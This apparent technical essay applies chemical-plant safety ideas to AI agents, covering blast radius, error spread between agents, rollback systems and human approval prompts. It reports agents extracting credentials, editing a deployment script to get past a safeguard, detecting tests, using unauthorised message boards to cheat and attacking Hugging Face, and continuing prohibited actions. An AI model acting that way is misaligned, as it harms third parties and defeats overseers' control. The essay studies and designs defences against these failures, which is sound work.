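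The 29.2% is therefore not a rate for everyday use. AISI also warns that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But simulation can't explain every case, because in July agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

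A broader simulation of ordinary work produced much lower rates. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get past a safeguard on a live system. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, it searched for credentials more often than Sol, which is a concern for designers mapping what an agent could reach.

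OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it after internal tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user and used external tools when that was unsafe. The model had also become more persistent on difficult tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The two are hard to separate because a more persistent agent tries more things.

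OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to passages of OpenAI's safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested. A good score for staying within scope is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been for an older model.

### Fewer accidents, the same worst case

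Training an agent to keep its effects small leaves its access unchanged and works only while the model behaves as its developers intended. It is therefore more like training a plant operator well than like installing a smaller tank, which is an inherent measure in Kletz's sense. Training can look like an inherent measure because it changes the agent itself.

Training an agent to limit its own effects is still worthwhile. Restraint can prevent mistakes that external limits allow, such as a refund for the wrong order at the right price. It also reduces the number of attempts that a sandbox or checking service has to stop. If the refund agent's 2,000 daily tickets produced serious flags at the rate in Astra's simulation, the shop would see a little over one a day. Halving that rate would save the shop a good deal of trouble. But if one of the remaining flagged actions refunded every past order,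 the shop could still lose as much as $9 million.

Amodei and colleagues hoped that work on side effects would prevent incidental harm "or at least bound" it. In theory, Armstrong and Levinstein's formula sets a bound. Suppose success is worth at most 10 points, μ is 100 and doing nothing scores zero. An AI that maximises U will then never choose a plan with an R above 0.1, because the penalty would exceed the 10 points it could gain.

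That bound applies to R, which measures a change in probability. A plan with a 1% chance of destroying the order database adds at most 0.01 to R, whether the database is worth $1,000 or $9 million. The AI must also calculate R from its own predictions. An agent that wrongly believes it is deleting a test volume, as PocketOS's agent said it did, would predict almost no impact. A language model trained to act with restraint has learned a tendency that may not hold in situations unlike its training.

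*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a newer version of AUP that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. It lets designers replace the Q-values with other scores, and it enforces the limit by adjusting λ while the agent works. If the shop set the limit at 1%, it could expect to average no more than about 20 bad tickets a day in the long run, though the guarantee would not limit the cost of any one ticket.

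After its own incidents that autumn, OpenAI did more than rely on restraint. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access.

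## Keeping one failure from causing others

Even when an agent's access is limited, its failure can still affect other agents. Suppose the online shop replaces its refund agent with four agents. One reads the tickets, the second looks up orders, the third applies the returns policy and the fourth pays. If the second agent returns the wrong date, the others can do their work correctly and still refund a customer who is owed nothing. Chemical engineers have dealt with spreading failures for much longer than developers of AI agents have.

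### How accidents spread through a plant

A burning tank heats its neighbours until the liquid inside them boils and the pressure rises. The liquid cools the steel it touches, but the steel above it gets hot and weakens, so a tank can burst even if its relief valve works. The blast can break nearby pipes, and pieces of the tank can fly hundreds of metres and puncture other tanks.

This happened in 1984 at San Juan Ixhuatepec, on the edge of Mexico City, where the state oil company Pemex stored liquefied petroleum gas in 6 spherical tanks and 48 cylindrical ones. Early on 19 November an 8-inch pipe broke. According to HSE, gas escaped for 5 to 10 minutes before it drifted to a flare and caught fire. The first tank exploded about 15 minutes after the leak began, and others kept exploding for an hour and a half. About 500 people died. HSE counts the terminal's layout among the causes. It also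 notes that the initial blast disabled the firefighting water system, which removed a defence against further explosions.

Spacing helps because the heat reaching a tank falls roughly with the square of its distance from the fire, so doubling the distance cuts the heat to about a quarter. Kletz recommended firebreaks about 15 metres wide between sections of a plant. Spacing does less against flying fragments, so designers also avoid pointing cylindrical tanks at other equipment and sometimes cover tanks with earth. But a spread-out plant needs more land and longer pipes, which hold more material and have more places to leak.

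### Paths between agents

Distance does nothing to separate two agents that read each other's messages. What matters is what they share:

| Path | How a failure could spread at the shop | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | An agent misstates the returns policy and the others repeat it | Check each claim against its source before other agents can use it | Extra time and computing for every message |
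| Shared memory | The misstated policy goes into notes that every agent reads the next day | Hold new notes back until someone confirms them, and give them an expiry date | Staff must review notes, and agents have to relearn what has expired |
| Shared files | An agent overwrites the price list that the others use | Let one agent write to each file and give the rest copies | Copies go out of date |
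| Shared credentials | An agent makes too many requests, and the payment service blocks the credential they all use | Give each agent its own credential | More credentials to issue, track and cancel |
| The same model | Every agent misreads the same sentence in the policy | Add a check of a different kind, such as a fixed rule | Someone must write the rule, and it covers only what they foresaw |

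These costs explain why companies leave the paths open. Agents that shared nothing at all couldn't divide up a task.

Agents can be connected in ways nobody planned. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, drawn from 15 public code repositories. In one of them, mini-SWE-agent, each agent works in its own container, a lightweight kind of sandbox, but the default settings put the containers on the same network. The researchers put new text in one container and could read it from another until they switched off the second container's network. The test used no AI models, so it doesn't show whether an agent would find this path.

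Before starting a group of agents, a designer can run the same check by writing a random string in one agent's environment and trying to read it from each of the others. The check should include agents that start later, because a leftover file can carry an error from one day's work to the next.

### How far an error can spread

Suppose each faulty agent passes its error to k others, and each of them accepts it with probability q. On average, one faulty agent then produces this many more:

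R = kq

If k = 5 and q = 0.3, R is 1.5. On average, one faulty agent leads to 1.5 more in the first round, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth. The error can spread without limit, but about one such error in three would die out by chance, usually because few or none of the first agents to receive it accept it.

If k = 2, R is 0.6 and the numbers shrink. The expected total, including the agent that started it, is:

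1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents

The calculation assumes that every agent has the same k and q, that agents accept or reject the error independently, that each message reaches an agent that hasn't seen the error yet, and that faulty agents send no more than k messages each. In a real group of 20, soon no agents would be left that hadn't seen the error. But an agent that gets the same false claim from three colleagues has three chances to accept it, and their agreement may make the claim more convincing.

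Wu and colleagues use the same formula but make k depend on how long an agent stays faulty, since more time lets it pass its error to more agents. If the shop stopped faulty agents twice as fast, k might fall from 5 to 2.5. R would then be 0.75, and the expected total would be 4 agents.

The expected total is very sensitive to q when R is close to 1. With k = 3 and q = 0.3, R is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 agents. If q is really 0.35, R is 1.05 and the formula gives no limit. Nobody is likely to know q that precisely, and q will differ from one error to another. A designer should therefore not rely on keeping R just below 1.

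A firebreak is more dependable. If the shop runs its agents in groups of 10 with no path between groups, an error that starts in one group can reach at most 10 agents, whatever k and q are. But the shop would have to keep separate notes and files for each group, and a useful discovery in one group wouldn't reach the others either.

### Experiments with groups of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records of agents working together in seven popular software frameworks for building groups of agents, and found 14 kinds of failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that about 42% of the failures came from how people had specified the system, for example with unclear roles, and about 37% from agents misunderstanding or failing to inform one another. The rest involved checking the work or deciding when to stop. According to *The Six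 Sigma Agent* (2026), the researchers concluded that better models alone wouldn't solve these problems, just as an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. They gave every arrangement the same tools and comparable computing budgets. People often quote their finding that groups of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while groups with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4.

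Those figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. They don't mean that the groups failed 17.2 or 4.4 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if n agents do independent subtasks and any one mistake spoils the result, the group fails at most n times as often as a single agent. For example, four agents that each fail 5% of the time fail as a group 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents in a group, so 17.2 couldn't be a ratio of failure rates under these assumptions. When they compared failure rates, they got ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. Their error amplification measure had no statistically significant link to performance once they had accounted for other features of the groups.

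The structure still mattered, but its effect depended on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate topics, a central coordinator cut the failure rate from 65.1% for a single agent to 36.9%. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, it raised the rate from 43.2% to 71.8%. Groups with a central coordinator also used 285% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than a single agent, while groups of independent agents used 58% more. A company with a task that doesn't divide well can use one agent, which avoids the extra tokens and leaves no paths for failures to spread between agents.

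Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single error through six frameworks. They gave the first agent in each workflow a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted the agents that repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually repeated or relied on the notice, even when some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In a model fitted to such data, an agent's chance of passing the error to another in a round ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, depending on the structure. Agents almost never dropped the error once they had accepted it. For an error like this, the q of 0.3 in the calculation above is optimistic.

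In two frameworks where a supervising agent directs several workers, an error planted in the supervisor spread to the whole group, but when the researchers planted it in a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The supervisor is therefore the best place for a check that uses a lot of resources. Early checks also save work. When the researchers corrected the error at step 2, the agents had produced one round of work based on it, but by step 6 they had produced 3.9 rounds on average.

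Xie and colleagues also built a program that counters errors without changing the system's structure. It sits between the agents, splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and can send doubtful claims for further checking. In at least 89% of runs, this kept the error from taking hold by the end. Checking everything thoroughly would take a lot of resources, so the program concentrates on influential agents and risky claims.

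Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found milder effects from errors that start with one agent. They used three Qwen models to test six workflows on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error lowered the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when it was in one agent's input, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input that all the agents shared.

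Xie and colleagues counted agents that adopted a claim they probably had little means of checking, whereas Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. An error can pass through several agents without changing the final answer, and other agents may have the correct facts. But when every agent starts from the same wrong document, none of them does. For the refund group, an error in the order database would probably do more harm than one agent misreading an order.

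Yu and colleagues also showed that the agent with the most obvious problem may not be the one that caused it, so an engineer who repairs only that agent may leave the source in place. They disabled one agent in a workflow and tried to identify it from the changes in all the agents' work. Picking the agent whose work had changed most was correct 43% of the time. A method that first subtracted the effect of bad input from earlier agents was correct 77% of the time.

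Agents can pass on harmful plans as well as false facts. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, such as checking a software release or handling a refund, and tested four models under three conditions:

| Model | Did harm on a normal task | Did harm when asked directly | Did harm when continuing another agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
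| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

In the last condition, the model received a history in which another agent had inspected the situation and was about to take a prohibited action. The only new instruction was to continue. Models that rarely or never did harm on their own often completed the action. A low rate of harm in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will respond when another agent has already gone wrong.

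The figures are rough, since each model ran each scenario only once per condition. The researchers also used a modified model to write the histories instead of collecting them from real failures. When they cut the histories short, glm-5.3-flash-ioa did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the remaining part contained a complete tool call and in none of the other 38. This suggests that a simple precaution would be to pass on facts but not half-finished actions, and to have the receiving agent check again that it has permission. Wu and colleagues also recommend fresh authorisation, but they haven't tested it.

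### When the checkers share a weakness

Failures can also occur together without spreading from one agent to another. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. For instance, PocketOS lost its visible backups along with its database because both were in the same volume.

Suppose the shop has two checkers review every refund, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, both miss the same wrong refund this often:

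0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. It divides each part's failures into a fraction β that strikes all the parts at once and a remainder that strikes them independently. If a fifth of the checkers' misses have a shared cause, β is 0.2. The shared misses are 2% of all wrong refunds, and each checker separately misses another 8%:

0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) = 2.64%

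Out of 1,000 wrong refunds, about 26 would get through instead of 10. A third checker of the same kind would barely help. If all three were independent, only 1 would get through. With the shared cause, about 20 would, because the third checker would also miss the refunds that this cause makes the other two miss.

The figure of one fifth is only an illustration. Plant engineers can estimate β from records of equipment failures, but designers of AI checkers have few comparable records. The available evidence suggests that they shouldn't assume β is small. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same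 company, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies.

The 60% describes which wrong answer the models gave, not how often they were wrong together, so it isn't a value of β. The pattern among stronger models still matters to a designer who hopes to solve the problem by buying better checkers. Two models that each miss only 5% of wrong refunds, but share half of those misses, would let through 0.025 + (0.025 × 0.025), or about 2.6%, which is no better than the original pair.

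The shop also cannot count on the checkers to correct each other by discussing a case. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes research in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views among debating agents. Asking the checkers to decide separately avoids that pressure but does not remove the weaknesses they share.

Giving the two checkers different evidence is likely to help more than using different models. If both read the same wrong delivery date, they will probably both approve the refund. The shop could have one of them use the courier's records instead of the shop's database. It could also replace one with a fixed rule that rejects any refund above the order's price. The rule can't be used to tell whether a kettle was broken, but it won't misread the policy as a language model might.

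### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents formed during a test in which no agent was supposed to communicate with another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so many of their figures are approximate.

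On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, but they all installed software through the same internal service. That service didn't keep its users' activity apart, so agents could see traces of one another and leave messages. That evening, one agent set up what became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

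By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared ways to cheat, assigned one another work and ran joint projects to find out how the exercise was scored. On 11 July one of these projects turned into an attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about the scoring. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the others.

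The incident partly fits the spread calculation. A post on a shared board can reach every reader, so k was potentially in the hundreds. With k that large, an error can keep spreading even if only 1 reader in 100 accepts it. But the 90% isn't an estimate of q, because the agents had read many messages from many others before they joined. They had also chosen to use the board, unlike most of the agents OpenAI launched.

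Like the supervisors in Xie and colleagues' experiment, some agents had far more influence than others. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with that agent.

Shared causes also mattered, because the agents ran on a few OpenAI models and many had an exercise they couldn't solve. Some might have cheated without any contact with each other. But METR found that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the rest. The total harm was therefore greater than the sum of 700 separate failures, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

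The activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended at about the same time early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why the runs ended.

OpenAI had earlier chances to close the path. METR reports that OpenAI said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists remedies including tighter network and access controls, more confined environments for running agents, and regular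 automated security tests.

A firebreak would have addressed the spread more directly. If OpenAI had run the agents in groups of 50, each group with its own software service and no path to the others, no message board could have had more than 50 members. For 20,000 agents, that would have meant running 400 copies of the service and keeping them all up to date. Separating the agents also wouldn't have removed the shared causes. Agents in several groups might still have started their own boards, because many would have had an impossible exercise and the same model's tendency to look for a way round it.

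## Making mistakes recoverable

Keeping agents apart limits how far an error spreads, but someone still has to repair the damage where the error began. Chemical engineers can build a vessel strong enough for the highest pressure the process could produce, or they can use thinner walls and add a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure and lets some of the contents out.

If the vessel is strong enough, operators have time to correct whatever raised the pressure. A relief valve, by contrast, has to open, and whatever comes out needs somewhere safe to go. At Bhopal in 1984, as Edwards describes in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* (2014), the vapour left its tank through a relief valve. A scrubber should then have cleaned it or a flare burned it, but the scrubber was not operating, and the corroded pipe to the flare had been removed and not yet replaced.

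Having an agent work on a draft resembles the strong vessel, because a bad change never reaches the live data and an employee can discard it. A backup is more like the relief valve, because it helps only if someone notices the mistake, the backup is intact and the restoration works. Leveson warns that returning software to an earlier state depends on detecting the error before it does damage, and she considers detection the real problem.

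### Sorting an agent's actions

A designer can take each action on the map of the agent's blast radius and put it in one of three groups:

- Reversible: a later action can restore the earlier state.
- Compensable: a second action makes good the first without restoring everything, as when a traveller cancels a hotel room and loses the deposit.
- Irreversible: no later action can repair the effect.

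For the online shop's refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Group | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel a ticket | Reversible | Let the agent act, and record the old label |
| Edit the returns guide | Reversible if the shop keeps old versions | Have the agent edit a draft |
| Delete a duplicate ticket | Irreversible unless deletion is delayed | Keep deleted tickets for 30 days |
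| Send a replacement kettle | Compensable until the parcel leaves | Pair the order with a cancellation |
| Pay a refund | Compensable only if the customer sends the money back | Hold payments for an hour, and ask an employee about large ones |
| Email a customer | Irreversible | Hold the email until a check has passed |

An action's group depends on more than the action itself. An employee can correct a wrong returns policy in the guide within minutes, but customers who have already read it may insist on it. PocketOS's deletion would have been reversible if it had been made through Railway's website. When a designer is unsure whether an action is reversible, it is safer to treat it as irreversible.

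### A treatment for each group

A snapshot is a copy of files or data at one moment. The software takes a snapshot before a risky step, checks the result and restores the copy if something is wrong. Restoring it also discards every good change made since the snapshot. If a shop restores a noon snapshot at 3 p.m., its employees lose three hours of work. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes.

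A rollback should also cover the agent's context. If the software restores the files but not the context, the agent may act on facts that are no longer true, such as the location of a file that the rollback removed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut text from an agent's context but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the files and context together and keeps a separate memory of what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

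Delayed deletion hides an item immediately but erases it later, so an employee can restore it in the meantime. The delay must be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistaken deletion, and the agent must not have permission to erase hidden items early. The shop pays for extra storage and keeps personal data longer.

Drafts suit tasks with several steps:

1. The software gives the agent a private copy of the files, so its changes don't affect the originals.
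2. Emails and payments go into an outbox instead of leaving immediately.
3. When the agent finishes, a check examines all the changes and waiting messages together.
4. If they pass, the software publishes the changes and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both.

Checking all the steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. An agent may have good reasons to read a log, summarise it and post the summary to a chat channel, but the result is a leak if the log contained a password. However, the agent can't get a reply to a message that is still in the outbox, so a long task may need several rounds of checking.

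When a draft isn't possible, the designer can pair each action with one that compensates for it. Database researchers call a sequence of such pairs a saga. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, and the trip is pointless without one. The software cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A cancellation can fail too, so the software has to alert someone when one does.

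An unsure agent can also pass the case to a person, as the predictive models do in Varshney's scheme. This causes the least disruption before the agent has changed anything. People's attention is limited, so human approval is reserved for the steps that still can't be undone.

### GoEX

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building undo into the software that runs a language model's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it. A person could therefore let the model act and check the result afterwards, provided the software could either undo the action or limit the damage.

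GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In reversal, the model writes a second command that should cancel the first. In versioning, the software saves the earlier state and can restore it. For a database, versioning holds the change open until the user confirms it. This guarantees that the user can undo the change, but other users may have to wait. Reversal avoids the wait but depends on the model writing the right command.

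GoEX can test a reversal before using it. The model writes a miniature version of the database, and the software runs the action and its reversal there to check whether the original contents return. The miniature may leave out a case that would expose a faulty reversal. For example, if every product in it costs $20, a reversal that sets all prices to $20 will pass the test but overwrite the different prices in the real database.

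For calls to online services, GoEX records which reversals worked. Patil and colleagues write that this allows the model "to be wrong at most once". That one mistake could still delete the only copy of something, so developers who need a guarantee can supply their own list of tested pairs of actions and reversals. The software can also make an action reversible when the service offers no way to undo it, for example by copying an email before deleting it.

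Sending an email cannot be undone once someone has read it. For such actions, GoEX relies on damage confinement, limiting the credentials the agent can use. The first version chose credentials by searching the user's request for the name of a service, a crude method that could give the agent access to a service the user mentioned only in passing. The paper describes a design and does not report how often undo succeeds.

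### What later systems achieved

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that uses drafts and an outbox. To measure how well it recovers, they ran five scripted failures three times each. After each run, they rolled back the agent's changes and tested whether the task could continue. They compared Cordon with Git, which most programmers use to keep versions of their files.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median number of differences left behind | Trials in which the task could continue |
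|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed those in most cases, but Git still didn't restore changed file permissions. A company that counts on Git to undo an agent's work should therefore test it on new files and permission changes as well as edited text.

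Cordon also intercepted all 45 risky workflows that the researchers wrote before any harmful effect became final. When a person approved every workflow, the average task took 22.7% longer, rising from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds including the wait for approval. Cordon caused no measurable loss in completed work on ordinary tasks from two benchmarks. The tests are small, and Cordon can reverse only changes made through tools it can observe.

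*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that records every tool call an agent makes. When a call fails, RAC tries again, then looks for another tool, and finally runs compensating actions to undo the earlier calls in reverse order. On simulated customer service tasks, RAC raised a plain agent's success rate from 82% to 97% for an airline, from 90% to 100% for a shop and from 45% to 99% for a phone company. With RAC, each phone company task took 58 seconds instead of 16 and used more than three times as many tokens.

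A system that declines a task without leaving side effects counts as successful in these tests. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its compensations in advance, had a 100% success rate on the phone company's tasks but completed only 2% of them, whereas RAC completed 99%. A buyer should therefore ask for both the success rate and the completion rate.

RAC did worse on a task where the third of three flight bookings always failed and the agent had to cancel the first two. It cleaned up fully in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that a stronger model doesn't guarantee a clean recovery. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action. That default is wrong for irreversible tools, which have no compensating action because their effects can't be undone.

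STRATUS, a group of agents that repair cloud services, undoes any repair that leaves the service worse and then tries another. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), its repairs succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as those of earlier agents. Undo gives an agent another attempt, but the model still has to find a repair that works. In the benchmark *SREGym* (2026), STRATUS had both the highest repair rate, 78.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the lowest, 40.4% with Kimi K2.5.

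Results from everyday use look much worse. Hapuarachchi searched public records on 50 systems and found 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Returning to an earlier state worked fully in only 1 of 15 reports. Logs did best, with 7 full recoveries and no failures in 25 reports, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it themselves. None of the coding tools offered a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside services.

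These reports show that recovery features fail in ways that laboratory tests miss. For example, one user of Kilo Code found that its revert button undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. The numbers aren't failure rates, because most of the reports come from pages where users describe bugs, and few people report that undo worked.

### A task of 200 steps

Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and one error spoils the task. The chance of completing 200 steps without an error is:

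0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Now suppose that checks catch nine in ten errors, and that the software reverses them so the agent can get the step right. Only 0.05% of steps then leave a lasting error:

0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The agent makes as many mistakes as before, one per task on average. The improvement comes entirely from catching and reversing them:

| Errors caught and reversed | Tasks that finish without a lasting error |
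|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

These figures assume that every step is reversible. If 10 of the 200 steps are not, the 90% falls to 86%, and nobody will be able to repair some of the remaining failures. If the irreversible steps come at the end of a task, the checks before them can catch an error and stop the agent before it sends or pays anything, although this reordering doesn't change the percentage by itself.

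The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, meaning one mistake doesn't change the chance of another, and that the checks are equally good at every step. A misunderstanding violates both assumptions. If the agent misreads the instructions in one task out of ten and no check catches the error, the 90% drops to about 81%. Trying again won't help, because the agent will probably misread them the same way. An early error may also affect many later steps, so if a check finds it at step 150, the software may have to undo most of the work done since the error.

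Dependence can also make the simple figure too pessimistic. Suppose half the tasks are easy and never go wrong, and the other half have a 1% error rate at each step. The average success rate per step is still 99.5%, but without recovery about 57% of tasks finish without an error, instead of 37%. A designer should therefore measure success rates for whole tasks as well as single steps.

### When stopping does harm

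Leveson notes that stopping after a fault is safe only if a system has a safe state to stop in and enough warning to reach it. A train has such a state, because its brakes come on if they lose air pressure, but an agent halfway through a job may not have one.

Suppose an agent is moving the shop's 150,000 orders to a new database, deleting each from the old one as it goes. If someone stops it after 90,000, neither database is complete. It is safer to keep using the old database while the agent copies everything, including new orders as they arrive. An employee then compares the two databases, and the shop switches to the new one in a single step. Before the switch, anyone can stop the agent and discard the copy. Afterwards, new orders exist only in the new database, so it is usually better to finish the job than to go back.

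If the connection fails just after the agent sends a payment, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. It may pay twice if it tries again, or leave a bill unpaid if it gives up. The shop's refunds are safe to retry because the payment service won't refund the same order twice. For other payments, the software can give each payment a unique number and reuse it for any retry, so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats.

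Leveson also describes three ways to stop a machine, each with a counterpart for agents. An operator can cut the power at once, let the machine finish its current task, or stop it immediately but leave the power on because losing power would cause damage. For the refund agent, finishing the current ticket is usually best. But if an attacker may be steering it, an employee should block its credentials at once and sort out the unfinished ticket by hand.

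Restarting needs as much care, since the agent shouldn't simply carry on from where it left off. After a crash, Cordon cancels a task that had not begun to act. If the task was partway through running commands, Cordon leaves the decision to a person, because it can't prove how far the commands got. Cordon doesn't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Some systems can't simply be stopped. If the refund agent stops for a day, 2,000 tickets wait and customers complain. If an agent that controls the cooling in a vaccine warehouse stops for a day, the vaccines may spoil. The shop can stop its agent on a slight suspicion, but the warehouse needs something else to take over first. An ordinary thermostat would do. It might waste electricity, but it needs no language model. Leveson gives a similar example of aircraft that are too unstable to fly by hand and carry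 a simpler analogue backup. The thermostat needs its own temperature sensor, or one faulty reading could make both controllers set the cooling wrongly, and the warehouse has to test the changeover regularly.

### What people catch when they approve actions

By default, Claude Code long asked a person before every action, which seems like a simple way to avoid irreversible mistakes. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the results.

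Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Another Anthropic engineering post puts the figure at roughly 93% and says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, which the company calls approval fatigue. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

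Anthropic's automatic classifier, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It allowed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89% to about 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and designed the study, and people might take more care with their own files than with a test project, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is still large.

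Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts because the agent can act freely inside the boundary and needs approval only to go outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. That should help with fatigue, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so each remaining prompt must also give the person something worth judging.

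Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, which is a promising sign. Many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read a plan more closely than a single command. *POLAR* (2026) works out how to reverse an action and shows the person those steps before approval. If it finds no way to reverse the action, the person knows that the decision is final.

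An approval should also cover only one action. Hapuarachchi describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI who clicked "allow always" when a software installation got stuck, then watched the agent run a command to delete the user's home folders. Cordon ties each approval to a particular action, destination and period.

An employee at the shop who spent a minute reviewing each of the day's 600 refunds would need 10 hours. If only 2% of refunds exceed $200, approving just those would take 12 minutes. The smaller ones would go through without review, and the daily allowance would limit the total. Anthropic similarly recommends auto mode for most work but tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

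### Where recovery falls short

Rolling back a sandbox doesn't retrieve data that has already left it, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. The shop can compensate for some leaks, for example by replacing a stolen password, but it can't give a customer a new home address. A designer should therefore treat reading confidential data as potentially irreversible if the agent can also send it out.

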